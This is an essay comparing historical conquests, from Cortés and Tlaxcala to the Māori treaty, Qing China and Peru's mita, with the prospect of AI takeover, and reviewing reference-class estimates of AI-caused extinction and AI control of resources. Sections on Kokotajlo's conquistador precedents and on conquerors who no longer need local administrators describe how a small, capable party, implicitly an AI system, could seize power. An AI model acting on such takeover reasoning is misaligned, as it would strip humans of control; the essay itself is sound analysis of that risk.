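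Keeping these privileges took constant effort. In 1552 the town council planned a delegation to the emperor and asked all Tlaxcalans to contribute, because the city could not afford the lawyers. It also commissioned a painting of the alliance to remind the emperor of what he owed them. Ten years later, councillors were still citing Cortés's promise to free them from tribute, and legal petitions over tribute continued for almost two centuries. But the Tlaxcalans still had something to offer, and in 1591 about 400 families agreed to settle the dangerous northern frontier in return for new privileges, including exemption from tribute.

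Marshall considers Tlaxcala's alliance with the Spanish a success, but much of the evidence concerns nobles such as the Salazar family, who used their ancestry to gain university degrees and church careers. Less of it concerns the commoners who paid tribute. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* reports that Tlaxcala lost its privileges over the centuries and became part of neighbouring Puebla for a time after independence. It is now a separate Mexican state.

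### How large an advantage conquest needs

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts uses Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for AI takeover. Pizarro entered the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, and Albuquerque had seized key Indian Ocean ports for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would have conquered Mexico. The conquistadors also knew how earlier conquests had gone, and were good at choosing allies and judging when they could break a promise.

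Critics such as Matthew Barnett replied that disease played a much larger part. Kokotajlo first added the caveat that such conquests may require a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. He notes that neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. In Mexico, Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed Cortés's allies too. After reading one of the books, Kokotajlo thought Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10 per cent chance of success without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent.

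Another reply is that a people who lose nine in ten of their members also lose the ability to organise, so their power falls by much more than 90 per cent. That helps explain why Spanish rule lasted, but not why Tenochtitlan fell, because the city fell less than a year after smallpox reached it and losses on that scale took about a century. The case for disease is stronger in Peru, where an epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

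Kokotajlo's case is weaker on how often small forces succeed. He says the conquistadors didn't have many failures, but Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River around 1600, and in 1641 Spain recognised their independence there. That arrangement largely held for two centuries, until Chile, with modern rifles and railways, occupied their land between 1861 and 1883. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697, partly because the Maya had no single emperor to capture.

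So a modest advantage was sometimes enough to win. But Kokotajlo's argument is mostly about who wins, not whether the losers survive. The Mexica lost their empire, yet more than 1.5 million Mexicans still speak Nahuatl, the language of both the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans.

### New Zealand and mainland Australia

In 1768 the British government told James Cook that if he found an inhabited southern continent, he should take possession of land only with the natives' consent. In 1787 it told Arthur Phillip, the first governor of New South Wales, to secure his party against the natives and start farming. Between those dates, Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks had reported that Australia's few inhabitants did not farm and wanted nothing the British offered them. A government committee asked Banks whether the inhabitants could stop 500 men from settling, and he said they certainly could not. Britain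 therefore treated the continent as *terra nullius*, land without an owner, and this remained the law until 1992.

The Māori had more leverage. They farmed, and they traded food and flax to visiting ships for muskets. They first used the muskets on one another, in wars that killed perhaps 20,000 people, and they adapted their fortified villages to withstand gunfire. Their chiefs also had authority to negotiate. By 1840 a private company inspired by Edward Gibbon Wakefield's colonisation schemes was already sending settlers, so refusing a treaty would not have kept the British out.

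More than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. Only 39 signed the English one, according to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum. The chiefs ceded sovereignty in the English text, but in the Māori text they ceded *kawanatanga*, or governance, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, the full exercise of chieftainship over their lands. Māori knew the word *kawanatanga* from the Bible and from the title of the governor of New South Wales, according to NZHistory, an official history website. Te Ara's *Māori- and English-language versions* cautions that the discussions before signing may have mattered more than either text. Britain also claimed authority over chiefs who had not signed.

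In 1840 New Zealand had about 2,000 settlers and perhaps 80,000 Māori, but by 1858 settlers were the majority. That year several tribes chose a king, partly to stop land sales, and in 1863 British troops invaded his territory. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori in trenches and bunkers repelled some 1,700 British troops. Victories like this made the war expensive, but the government still confiscated land.

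Māori sold most of the land they lost. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner 2000) reports that they owned more than 60 million acres in 1800 and 7 million in 1911, a loss of 88 per cent. The government confiscated only a few million acres. But the Treaty of Waitangi gave the Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land, so at first Māori could not sell to a higher bidder. Later laws broke up tribal ownership, which let buyers deal with individuals who needed money.

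| | Māori | Aboriginal people of mainland Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Britain founded a colony | 1840 | 1788 |
| Population then | About 80,000 | Perhaps 300,000 to over 1 million |
| Lowest population | About 42,000 (1896) | Under 100,000 (early 1900s) |
| Recent population | 887,000 (2023) | About 980,000, with Tasmania and Torres Strait Islanders (2021) |
| Share of the country's people | 18% | 4% |
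| National treaty | 1840 | None |

As in the Americas, some of the recovery came from more people choosing to identify as members. Both peoples survived, but a much larger share of Aboriginal people probably died, and most of their 250 or so languages have no young speakers.

The Treaty of Waitangi became more useful to the Māori long after they had lost the power that produced it. In 1975 parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and in 1985 it allowed the tribunal to examine breaches dating back to 1840. The tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* explains that its members must decide issues raised by differences between the Māori and English texts. Most of the tribunal's recommendations are not binding, but they have led to apologies, and to land transfers and payments worth a small fraction of what the Māori lost.

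Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have gained legally recognised rights over about half of Australia without a treaty. Many of these rights are limited, and much of the land is desert or remote country that few settlers wanted.

### Meiji Japan

Japan is the best-known case of a weaker party that caught up with stronger powers. An American naval squadron under Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and demanded access to Japanese ports. By 1858 Japan had signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. A new government took power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor and built a conscript army, railways and modern industry. Foreigners lost their exemption in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

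Fearon uses Japan's defeat of Russia to illustrate hidden strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia conceded little because it thought Japan would not dare attack. If Japan had revealed its plans, Russia might have agreed to a compromise, but the plans would have been less likely to work.

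Few weaker peoples started with Japan's advantages. Japan had more than 30 million people, a long-established state and high literacy. Smallpox had circulated there for centuries, and few Westerners wanted to farm its land.

Hawaii also adapted quickly. It introduced a written constitution in 1840, and Britain and France recognised its independence in 1843. But by 1890 disease had reduced the native population to about 40,000, and foreigners controlled most of the sugar industry. American and European residents overthrew the queen in 1893, while United States marines were ashore, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Japan meanwhile treated the Ainu of Hokkaido much as other settlers treated native peoples, taking their land for Japanese farmers.

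### Disease, dates and settler numbers

Leverage probably explains little of the difference in deaths between Australia and New Zealand. Smallpox spread through southeastern Australia in 1789 and again around 1830, while New Zealand largely escaped it. Māori deaths came mainly from other introduced diseases and from the musket wars.

Growing humanitarian concern does not fully explain why Britain signed a treaty with the Māori in 1840. By then the anti-slavery movement had turned its attention to native peoples, and Britain's treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment. But Britain had founded South Australia only four years earlier, under many of the same humanitarian influences. The Colonial Office told the colony's organisers to respect Aboriginal land rights. They promised to do so wherever such rights "may be found to exist", and then found none.

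The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of leverage. By 1836 every land title in Australia depended on the claim that the Crown owned the continent, so recognising Aboriginal ownership would have threatened existing settlers. According to Publishers Weekly, Banner's later book *Possessing the Pacific* compares colonies from Australia to Alaska and identifies three central factors: the speed of settlement, the political organisation of native peoples and, above all, whether they farmed. British officials associated farming with ownership, but farming peoples also usually lived more densely and were better able to fight. A lack of leaders who could sign an agreement was probably not decisive. In 1835 speculators claimed to have bought over half a million acres near what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal leaders, and the government declared the deal void.

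Settler numbers best explain what happened after an agreement. In New Zealand, the Māori lost most of their land under the same treaty as the number of settlers grew. In California, federal officials negotiated 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852, but the gold rush was under way and the Senate refused to ratify them. The native population fell from about 150,000 in the late 1840s to 30,000 by 1870. In Fiji, which Britain annexed in 1874, the first governor protected native land so firmly that he discouraged white settlement. Fijians still own more than 80 per cent of the land, although they had much less military power than the Māori.

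So leverage seems to affect whether the stronger party negotiates, and sometimes what legal claims the weaker party's descendants inherit. It does much less to protect people from disease or to hold back a growing settler population. Fiji's governor avoided the commitment problem by keeping settler numbers from growing quickly, but he chose to do this, and the Fijians could not have forced him to.

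### Whether a better strategy was available

Claire Zabel's 2026 essay *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* draws lessons from Mexico, New Zealand and Australia, though she is a layperson and read much less about the last two. She advises a weaker people to coordinate, quickly adopt the newcomers' technology, learn their language and internal divisions, and show that it could harm their interests, preferably without violence. Fearon's account of Japan complicates the last point, because showing strength can reveal how one plans to use it.

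A reader of the essay replied that allying quickly with the Spaniards still looked like a good strategy. Zabel doubts that this was so obvious, since the Spaniards wanted gold and forced labour more than trade with a working empire. She also asks whether Tlaxcala gained at other peoples' expense. It probably did in part, because Tlaxcala was valuable to Cortés only while Tenochtitlan resisted. If every city had offered to join him, none could have asked for much in return.

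Moctezuma's choices were even harder. Killing Cortés might have given him time to learn about horses and steel, or it might have brought a larger and angrier army. Cortés was acting without the king's approval, so a later expedition might have behaved differently, but Moctezuma had no way to know that. Zabel concludes that the best strategy remains unclear even with centuries of hindsight.

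## How conquered populations shaped the order that followed

Sixty years after the Mexica lost their war with Cortés, the towns of central Mexico were still collecting taxes, hearing lawsuits and granting land in Nahuatl. A small group of conquerors can win a war without knowing who owns which field, who owes how much maize, or whom the villagers will obey, but they need to know these things to govern. They can spend decades training their own officials, or leave the existing ones in place and collect the revenue. Officials who stay keep using the laws, language and land records they know, and the conquerors' institutions develop around them.

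Rome governed its provinces through local landowners. According to the historian Bret Devereaux's essay series *Rome*, the first emperor had only a few hundred senior officials for about 50 million people. Town councils of rich local landowners ran the courts and markets and collected the taxes, and the Romans founded towns where there were none. *Indigenous Life After the Conquest* reports that the Mexica seem to have done something similar after conquering the Toluca valley in the 1470s, setting up a small city-state there, Tepemaxalco, to govern the locals.

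### The Nahua city-states

The Nahuas, or speakers of Nahuatl, lived in hundreds of small states. Each state, called an *altepetl*, had its own territory, traditions and hereditary ruler, the *tlatoani*. Its named districts, often four or eight, supplied taxes and labour in a fixed rotation. In *Postconquest Nahua Society and Concepts Viewed Through Nahuatl Writings*, James Lockhart traced these states through the colonial period using documents that Nahua clerks wrote in Nahuatl from about 1550 to 1800.

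The Spaniards gave the tribute and labour of each altepetl to a single Spaniard as an *encomienda*, then made the altepetl a parish, and later a municipality with a Spanish-style council. Lockhart (1992), in *Complex Municipalities*, cautions that the sequence may have been this neat in only a minority of places, because many of the most important states had several rulers and the new boundaries often did not match the old ones.

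The ruler's office gradually became an elected governorship, though people often went on calling the governor *tlatoani*. Below him were *alcaldes*, who judged cases, and *regidores*, or councillors. These men represented leading families in a Spanish town, but in an altepetl each represented a district, and the number of judges tended to grow until every major district had one.

In Tlaxcala, colonial government came to follow the political divisions that existed before the conquest. Tlaxcala was made up of four altepetl, or Nahua city-states. The first council the Spaniards designed for it ignored this division, which led to infighting. From 1545, each altepetl supplied one judge, three councillors and its hereditary ruler, who had a permanent seat, and the governorship rotated among the four. The city kept four separate funds in a single chest, and the delegation it sent to Spain in 1562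 had four members.

The courts mixed old and new in the same way. In 1584 a commoner named Simón de Santiago petitioned a native council in Tulancingo, north-east of Mexico City, about a neighbour who had stolen a turkey from him and then beaten up his wife. Simón, the neighbour and the judges were all Nahuas. Simón addressed the judges in the pre-conquest style of oratory. The neighbour wore a loincloth under a Spanish shirt, and had hit Simón with a native digging stick that had a new iron tip.

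In a village near Mexico City, a woman named Ana asked the council for land to build a house on. She gave the councillors tortillas and *pulque*, an alcoholic drink, and they measured out a plot. Ana promised to burn incense to Saint Michael, because the land was his. Before the conquest, a feast had also sealed such grants, and the land had belonged to the group's god. Lockhart calls this pattern "Double Mistaken Identity". The Spaniards saw a Spanish council and a Catholic saint, while the Nahuas saw their own institutions with new titles, and neither had much reason to look closer.

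Lockhart and the linguist Frances Karttunen collected the Spanish words in every Nahuatl text they knew of and found that Nahuatl changed in three fairly distinct stages. Labour and government changed at about the same times.

| Period | Nahuatl | How Spaniards got temporary workers | Town government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1519 to about 1545 | Almost no Spanish words except names | One Spaniard received the labour of a whole altepetl | The hereditary ruler, with his old powers |
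| About 1545 to 1645 | Hundreds of Spanish nouns, but almost unchanged grammar | The altepetl sent workers in rotation, in small groups for many employers | A governor and council |
| After about 1645 | Spanish verbs, prepositions and sounds as well | Individuals hired themselves out for wages | A looser group of current and past officers, while many large altepetl split up |

The timing depended on how much contact the two peoples had. There were few Spaniards at first, and their numbers grew while the Nahua population fell. In Yucatán, where there was less contact, the Mayan language reached the third stage only in the eighteenth century. But Lockhart argues that native society determined the form of the changes. Spanish officials failed when they tried to set up the same institutions in regions that had nothing like an altepetl.

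His evidence comes mostly from town clerks, so it favours places where town government worked and covers local affairs. No Nahua council chose a viceroy or set the rate of tribute. A dispute over a church bell shows that the Spanish magistrate had the final say. In 1582 the two halves of Tulancingo agreed to share the bell's cost, and one half borrowed 100 pesos from a Spaniard to pay for it. When the other half failed to repay its 50 pesos, the lender sued the wrong half. The magistrate jailed several of its officials. After the defaulters admitted the debt, he jailed some of them too, without releasing the first group.

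The altepetl protected Nahua law, but it also supplied the forced labour that the Spaniards demanded and so helped them exploit Nahua workers. It became less useful to the Spaniards once they could hire workers individually. By the nineteenth century, the leading families of small towns had switched to Spanish, and Nahuatl record-keeping had ended. Lockhart leaves open how much of the older pattern passed into Mexican life in general.

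### The post-Roman West

The western half of the Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, and Goths, Franks and other newcomers founded kingdoms on its land. Many of their leaders had been Roman commanders, including Alaric, whose Goths sacked Rome in 410, so the breakup was partly a civil war. Devereaux considers separately what survived of words, institutions and things, and reaches a different answer for each.

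Roman language, religion, law and literature mostly survived. Devereaux explains that outside Britain, the newcomers were minorities who learned Latin and in time joined the Roman church. In 506 a Visigothic king reissued the Roman law code for his subjects. Odoacer, who deposed the last western emperor in 476, redistributed a third of Italy's land, or perhaps only a third of the tax on it, so most of the land stayed with its owners. The new kings needed more literate administrators than their followers could supply. Some Roman aristocrats in Gaul took this work, while others made careers in the church. By about 600 the Roman and Frankish aristocracies there had intermarried and become one.

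Roman institutions did much worse. By the fourth century the empire had a bureaucracy of about 35,000 and a professional army of around 400,000. The kings who took over wanted to keep this kind of government but lacked the money and trained staff. Even a major Frankish army of the eighth century had only 10,000 to 20,000 men, most of them amateurs. The city of Rome shrank from a million people to about 80,000, and the remaining inhabitants of Arles moved inside their amphitheatre, using it as a town wall. Much of the decline was under way before the newcomers arrived, because the emperors had taken powers and money from the town councils.

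Conquerors sometimes want to rule through existing institutions but can't. The church was the main exception. It ran schools that trained its clergy in theology, law and administration, while secular schools were closing because the central government no longer hired their pupils. Bishops took over work that governors had once done, and their dioceses kept the boundaries of Roman city territories. Kings then employed clergy as officials.

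Population and living standards collapsed. Devereaux cites a survey of the countryside near Rome in which the number of inhabited sites fell by three quarters. Some of that fall is only apparent, because later villagers built in wood and used less pottery, which makes their sites harder to find. But by one set of estimates, Italy didn't regain its population of AD 164 until about 1250. Devereaux first wrote that skeletons also got shorter in the fifth century, then posted a correction because a larger study in 2019 found that people grew taller as the population fell, probably because there was less disease. The other evidence, including diet and trade, still points to greater poverty.

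The survival of their language overstates how well the conquered people of Gaul fared. A farmer there around 550 spoke much the same language as his great-great-grandparents and belonged to a diocese with the same borders as their city's territory, but he probably lived in a flimsier house, owned less, and had fewer neighbours than they did.

### The Manchus in China

The Manchus numbered at most a few hundred thousand when they took Beijing in 1644, while China had well over 100 million people. They had already set up six ministries on the Ming model in 1631, and as the Qing dynasty they kept the Ming ministries and reissued most of the Ming law code. In 1646 they resumed the examinations that selected officials for their knowledge of the Confucian classics, and these continued until 1905. They generally paired a Manchu with a Chinese colleague in the top posts in the capital, and nearly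 all county magistrates were Chinese.

This left the Manchus considerable room to rule as they liked. Their hereditary military organisation, the Eight Banners, garrisoned the major cities. They governed Mongolia and Tibet through a separate office that the Ming never had. In 1645 they ordered Chinese men to shave the front of the head and wear the rest of their hair in a long braid, the queue, and killed many who refused. The rule lasted until the dynasty fell.

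The Manchus gradually lost their language to Chinese. Eighteenth-century emperors scolded their bannermen for speaking Manchu poorly, and by the nineteenth century most Manchus in Beijing spoke Chinese at home, although the government kept producing documents in Manchu until the dynasty fell. China counted about 10.4 million Manchus in its 2020 census, but only a handful of elderly people in the north-east are native speakers. The Xibe of Xinjiang, whose ancestors the Qing sent there as soldiers in 1764, still speak a closely related language.

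Historians disagree about whether the Manchu conquerors had become Chinese. In 1996 Evelyn Rawski argued that the Qing succeeded largely because they could draw on their ties with the peoples of Inner Asia. Ho Ping-ti replied two years later that adopting Chinese government and culture made the Manchus' long rule possible. Mark Elliott's *The Manchu Way* (2001) explains how the Manchus could lose most of their language and still remain a separate people. Membership of the banners gave them stipends, their own quarters in the cities and a distinct legal status. This fits Barth's view that a group depends more on its boundary than on its customs.

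The boundary also made the Manchus easy to identify when the dynasty collapsed. More than two and a half centuries after the conquest, they were a small minority, vulnerable to the people they had ruled. In October 1911 revolutionaries in Xi'an stormed the Manchu quarter and killed thousands of its inhabitants.

### Whether the conquered were really the weaker side

Rome and China may be the wrong cases to learn from, because the conquered were more capable than their conquerors in almost everything except war. The Franks and the Manchus came out of the fighting in charge, but the societies they took over had more people, more wealth, better records and far more experience of running a large state. The influence of the conquered may show only that soldiers who capture a sophisticated government are wise to keep it running.

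This objection is largely right about Rome and China. A Frankish king relied on Roman clerks because he couldn't easily replace them. A conqueror better than the conquered at both fighting and administration could have chosen whether to rely on them.

Conquerors who are skilled at government can still depend on the people they conquer if they are too few to do the work themselves. The Spaniards in Mexico had steel, ocean-going ships, an alphabet and long practice in running towns and courts, but they governed through the altepetl, the local Nahua states, for generations. In British India around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service governed some 300 million people with the help of Indian clerks, police and princes.

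A conqueror's shortage of administrators gives the conquered population only limited protection, because the shortage can end. In Mexico, native self-government lost ground as the number of Spaniards grew and they learned to deal with Nahuas directly. An AI system that could collect revenue and keep records without human help might never have this shortage.

Post-Roman Britain helps show which conditions matter. Its Roman government had withered away, and its towns were gone by about 420, decades before the Angles and Saxons arrived in force, so the newcomers had little to take over. English is a Germanic language, whereas French and Spanish descend from Latin.

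| | Conquered people in the large majority | A working administration to take over | Marriage between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | Yes | Yes | Common |
| Gaul | Yes | Partly, and the church | Among aristocrats, by about 600 |
| Qing China | Yes | Yes | Mostly forbidden until 1902 |
| Post-Roman Britain | Less clearly | No | Yes, but how often is uncertain |

In all three successful cases, the conquered were numerous and useful to the administration, and their influence lasted. Intermarriage is less important than people often assume. It seems to affect whether the conquerors remain a separate people more than whether the old institutions survive. In Gaul it merged two ruling classes, and in Mexico it helped create the mixed population that most Mexicans now belong to. But the Qing kept Manchus and Chinese civilians apart for most of the dynasty, and China's laws and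 examinations still lasted.

Three successes and one failure are weak evidence for a rule, and historians know these cases well partly because so many of the records survived. Being numerous and useful also did not spare people from heavy demands, and in the Andes it was the reason for those demands.

### The lasting effect of Peru's labour draft

The *mita*, the labour draft for the Andean mines, depended on native institutions. The Spaniards took its name from the Incas' labour tax and made native leaders responsible for delivering the men. From 1573 to 1812, more than 200 communities had to keep a seventh of their adult men at work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. A leader who delivered too few men had to pay silver to hire substitutes.

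In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Melissa Dell (2010) tested whether the mining labor draft still affects living standards. Every community inside a fixed boundary had owed the same share of its men, while those outside had owed none. Climate and soil usually change gradually, so if living standards today change abruptly at the old boundary, the draft is a likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

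Dell's comparison works only if the two sides of the boundary were alike before the labor draft began. Much of the boundary ran along the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and population change suddenly, so she used only a stretch in southern Peru that crosses the highlands. Altitude there is nearly identical on both sides, and similar shares of people speak indigenous languages. Spanish assessments of how much tribute each district could pay, made just before the draft began, were also about the same on both sides. She left out the city of Cusco, which was probably richer because it had been the Inca capital. Including it would have made the effect look larger.

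Dell found that households in former mita districts consumed about 25 per cent less in 2001 than those across the boundary. Her sample had only 1,000 to 1,500 households, depending on how far from the boundary she looked. Her most flexible model, which allows for differences by latitude and longitude, gives estimates of 19 to 28 per cent, but they are too uncertain to rule out zero. The heights of more than 100,000 schoolchildren are better evidence, and they show that stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common where the mita had applied.

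Dell proposes that mita districts fared worse because they had fewer large estates, or *haciendas*. To keep workers available for the mines, the colonial government discouraged Spaniards from setting up estates there, so native communities kept more of their shared land. Soon after the draft ended, the new Peruvian state abolished communal ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles. Outsiders seized much of the land, and revolts and cattle theft followed. Landowners across the boundary had secure titles and the connections to get roads built. Farmers in the old mita districts still have worse roads and are more likely to grow food only for themselves.

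So a native institution survived because it suited the people exploiting it, and left its members unprotected when the state stopped recognising it. Dell's 25 per cent measures the difference between two kinds of subordination, not the harm done by conquest. The people on the other side of the boundary had been conquered too, and many of them worked on the haciendas. Nobody can observe how either group would have lived without the Spaniards.

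Migration may account for part of the gap. In the 29 districts covered by church records from 1689, 52.5 per cent of people outside the draft area had ancestors whom the state had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35 per cent inside it. If the people who fled the draft were healthier or more skilled than those who stayed, their descendants might be better off for that reason.

Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so 50 districts may provide much less independent evidence than 50 unrelated ones. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that many studies linking modern outcomes to the distant past may be picking up such patterns by accident. They propose replacing the historical cause with random noise that has a similar geography and checking whether the noise predicts modern outcomes equally well. *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set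 of slides on the same problem, uses Dell's study to illustrate how to fit a directional trend, but says it does not aim to disprove the original results. If southern Peru simply gets poorer in one direction, a line drawn across it could appear to cause the difference between the two sides. Dell's controls for location address this, but the model with the most thorough controls is also the least precise. The draft seems likely to have done some lasting harm, but how much is uncertain.

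### Bolivia's constitution of 2009

Potosí is now in Bolivia, where descendants of the drafted communities helped rewrite the constitution. In the 2001 census, 62 per cent of Bolivians aged 15 or over identified with an indigenous people, mostly Quechua or Aymara. Few of their grandparents could vote, because Bolivia required voters to be literate until after its 1952 revolution. In 2005 voters elected Evo Morales, an Aymara leader of coca growers, as the country's first indigenous president, and in January 2009 about 61 per cent approved a new constitution.

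Bolivia's 2009 constitution defines the country as a "plurinational" state and makes 36 indigenous languages official alongside Spanish. Indigenous courts have the same rank as ordinary ones, and indigenous communities can replace municipal government with their own forms of rule. The constitution gives indigenous peoples a share in national decisions, which the Nahua councils of colonial Mexico never had, as well as in local ones.

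It came more than 470 years after the Spanish conquest, and old institutions were only part of the reason. Andean communities, many of them organised as *ayllus* (groups of families with shared land), had kept alive a tradition of self-government and a memory of revolt. But peasant unions and the vote were also major causes, and both depended on indigenous people being numerous. In Guatemala, where indigenous people make up a slightly smaller share of the population and have been more politically divided, voters in 1999 rejected constitutional changes that would have recognised indigenous peoples and their languages.

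Bolivia's smaller peoples have gained less. A 2009 electoral law reserved seven of the 130 seats in the lower house for indigenous minorities. In 2011 Morales's government tried to build a road through the lowland territory of the Tsimané, Yuracaré and Mojeño-Trinitario peoples, and police broke up their protest march with tear gas.

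## What base rate the historical record supports

Stronger parties overran both the Beothuk and the Aymara. The last known Beothuk died in St John's in 1829, while Aymara voters helped approve Bolivia's constitution in 2009. Since a single case can support almost any forecast, finding out how such encounters usually end requires counting many of them. Reference-class forecasting starts with the base rate, which is the share of similar past cases that ended in a given way, and then adjusts for anything unusual about the new case.

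The method works well for everyday tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who distrusts its wider use, describes some of the evidence in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Japanese students who expected to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline actually finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished earlier essays, the students correctly said one day before the deadline. Detailed planning made forecasts worse. People who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

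### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff applied the method to superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which he calls a rough, non-academic exercise. He believed nobody had tried this before. He looked for classes of event that the arrival of such an AI would plausibly belong to, judging by what someone could know beforehand. Five of these classes are relevant to extinction, and the figures below are for the first fifty years.

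| Reference class | What he measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A far more intelligent species emerges | Share of other species that die out | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Other suspected threats, such as asteroids and biological war | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions that could have looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
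| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% |

A sixth class, governments and corporations, is relevant only to how much an AI might control. Freitas-Groff weighted estimates equally by default, gave less weight to near-duplicates, and sometimes used his own judgment about which were most informative. He gave the most weight to the class of new species, then to the other extinction threats, and much less to the rest.

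Estimates of extinction after a new species arrives range from 0 to 67 per cent. The highest is the share of megafauna genera that disappeared soon after humans arrived. One of the zero estimates comes from islands, where introducing another plant-eating mammal did not affect whether native birds died out, but each extra predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

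The forecast covers fifty years, but a species can take thousands of years to cause extinctions. Freitas-Groff assumed that an AI might do as much computation in those fifty years as humans had in their whole history, and so cause as many extinctions. He also gave weight to the possibility that an AI would act no faster than an animal species, in which case he set the figures based on humans to zero.

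The estimate from inventions depends heavily on how he counts them. No invention has killed everyone so far. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared without causing extinction, the statistical rule he uses puts the chance that the next one will at 1 / (2*n* + 2). For the same history, his figures imply either about nine broad categories of threatening invention, which gives 5 per cent, or about 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.6 per cent.

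Depending on how the reference classes are combined, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 0.01 to about 17 per cent, with a geometric mean of 0.03 per cent and an arithmetic mean of 4 per cent. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranges from 5 to 60 per cent, with a geometric mean of 16 per cent and an arithmetic mean of 26 per cent.

### Why the averages are so far apart

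For the share of species lost, the arithmetic mean is about thirteen times the geometric mean. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, so one large estimate can dominate it. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so one tiny estimate can pull it down a long way. (Freitas-Groff multiplies odds rather than percentages, which makes little difference when the percentages are small.)

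Three of his estimates show the effect. About half of all megafauna species died out soon after humans arrived. As far as he knows, the seven other great ape species have wiped out nothing, so the average across all eight is 6.25 per cent. The average across some 450 primate species is 0.11 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is 19 per cent and the geometric mean is 4 per cent.

Adding a zero to the list would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were. Freitas-Groff therefore replaces each 0 with the next-lowest estimate and each 1 with the next-highest (winsorising). In this example, replacing the zero with a second 0.11 per cent lowers the geometric mean to 1.7 per cent, while using 0.01 per cent would lower it to 0.9 per cent. The history of species gives no reason to prefer either replacement.

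Most of the gap between the means therefore comes from a disagreement about what AI resembles. Dividing by eight makes sense for estimating what happens when a new species of clever ape evolves. But if AI gets as far ahead of humans as humans were of mammoths, the undivided 50 per cent is more relevant. Freitas-Groff accepts that humans may be a special case, but adds that they are probably also the most intelligent case, so superhuman AI could be more dangerous than the averages suggest. The decimals are not reliable, because his summary gives the two means as 6.69 and 0.524 per cent, while the detailed part of his document gives 8.24 and 0.907.

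Using the share of species lost as humanity's chance of extinction also assumes that humans are a typical species. In the online discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested that people facing AI would be more like the other human species that met *Homo sapiens*, because AI would probably compete with us for resources more than we did with elephants. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 human species, or 6 per cent, had died out because of ours, and that the evidence was too unclear to use.

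But many of those 18 had disappeared before modern humans could have met them. At least four other kinds of human were probably alive when modern humans spread out of Africa: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia, and the small-bodied peoples of the islands of Flores and Luzon. None survives as a separate population, but Neanderthals and Denisovans have living descendants, and Freitas-Groff doesn't count interbreeding as extinction. The rate could be one in 18 or four in four, depending on which species and outcomes are included.

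### Why control comes out likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff was surprised that control came out so much more likely than extinction, but he gives three reasons for the result. AI already looks capable of taking over much of the economy. Humans, governments and companies have all captured a huge share of the world's resources, and humans now use about half of all land. Several inventions have transformed society, but none has caused human extinction.

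These measures of control differ in kind. The average for governments and corporations includes the share of people who are citizens of a state, 99.9 per cent, and government spending, which voters partly control. Control is also measured as a share, whereas extinction is a probability, so an average of 16 per cent could mean that AI will certainly control a sixth of everything or that there is a one-in-six chance it will control everything. Freitas-Groff said in the discussion that he meant the share of civilisation's future value that will depend on what AI systems do. People could still be in charge if they decided what the systems did. His own rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 per cent of our future.

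The higher average for control, 26 per cent, looks like a mistake. It is a geometric mean of four classes whose own geometric means are 0.014, 9, 29 and 56 per cent. Weighting the four equally would give about 5 per cent, and Freitas-Groff reports giving the most weight to new species, the class with the lowest figure. But even 1 per cent would be far above the 0.03 per cent he gets for extinction with the same method, so his main finding probably still holds.

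### Missing and miscounted cases

Freitas-Groff left out human conquests. He considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, including a forecast that 90 per cent of minority languages would die out, but decided that much of this was absorption rather than extinction. Leaving conquests out was reasonable for a forecast of extinction, but it removes the cases that writers on AI takeover cite most often. Those cases are difficult to add back, partly because peoples who vanished left few records.

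Suppose that 100 small peoples met a conqueror and 30 of them left no descendants. If historians know about 60 of the 70 survivors but only five of the 30 that died out, they will find five extinctions in 65 cases, or 8 per cent, when the true rate was 30. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

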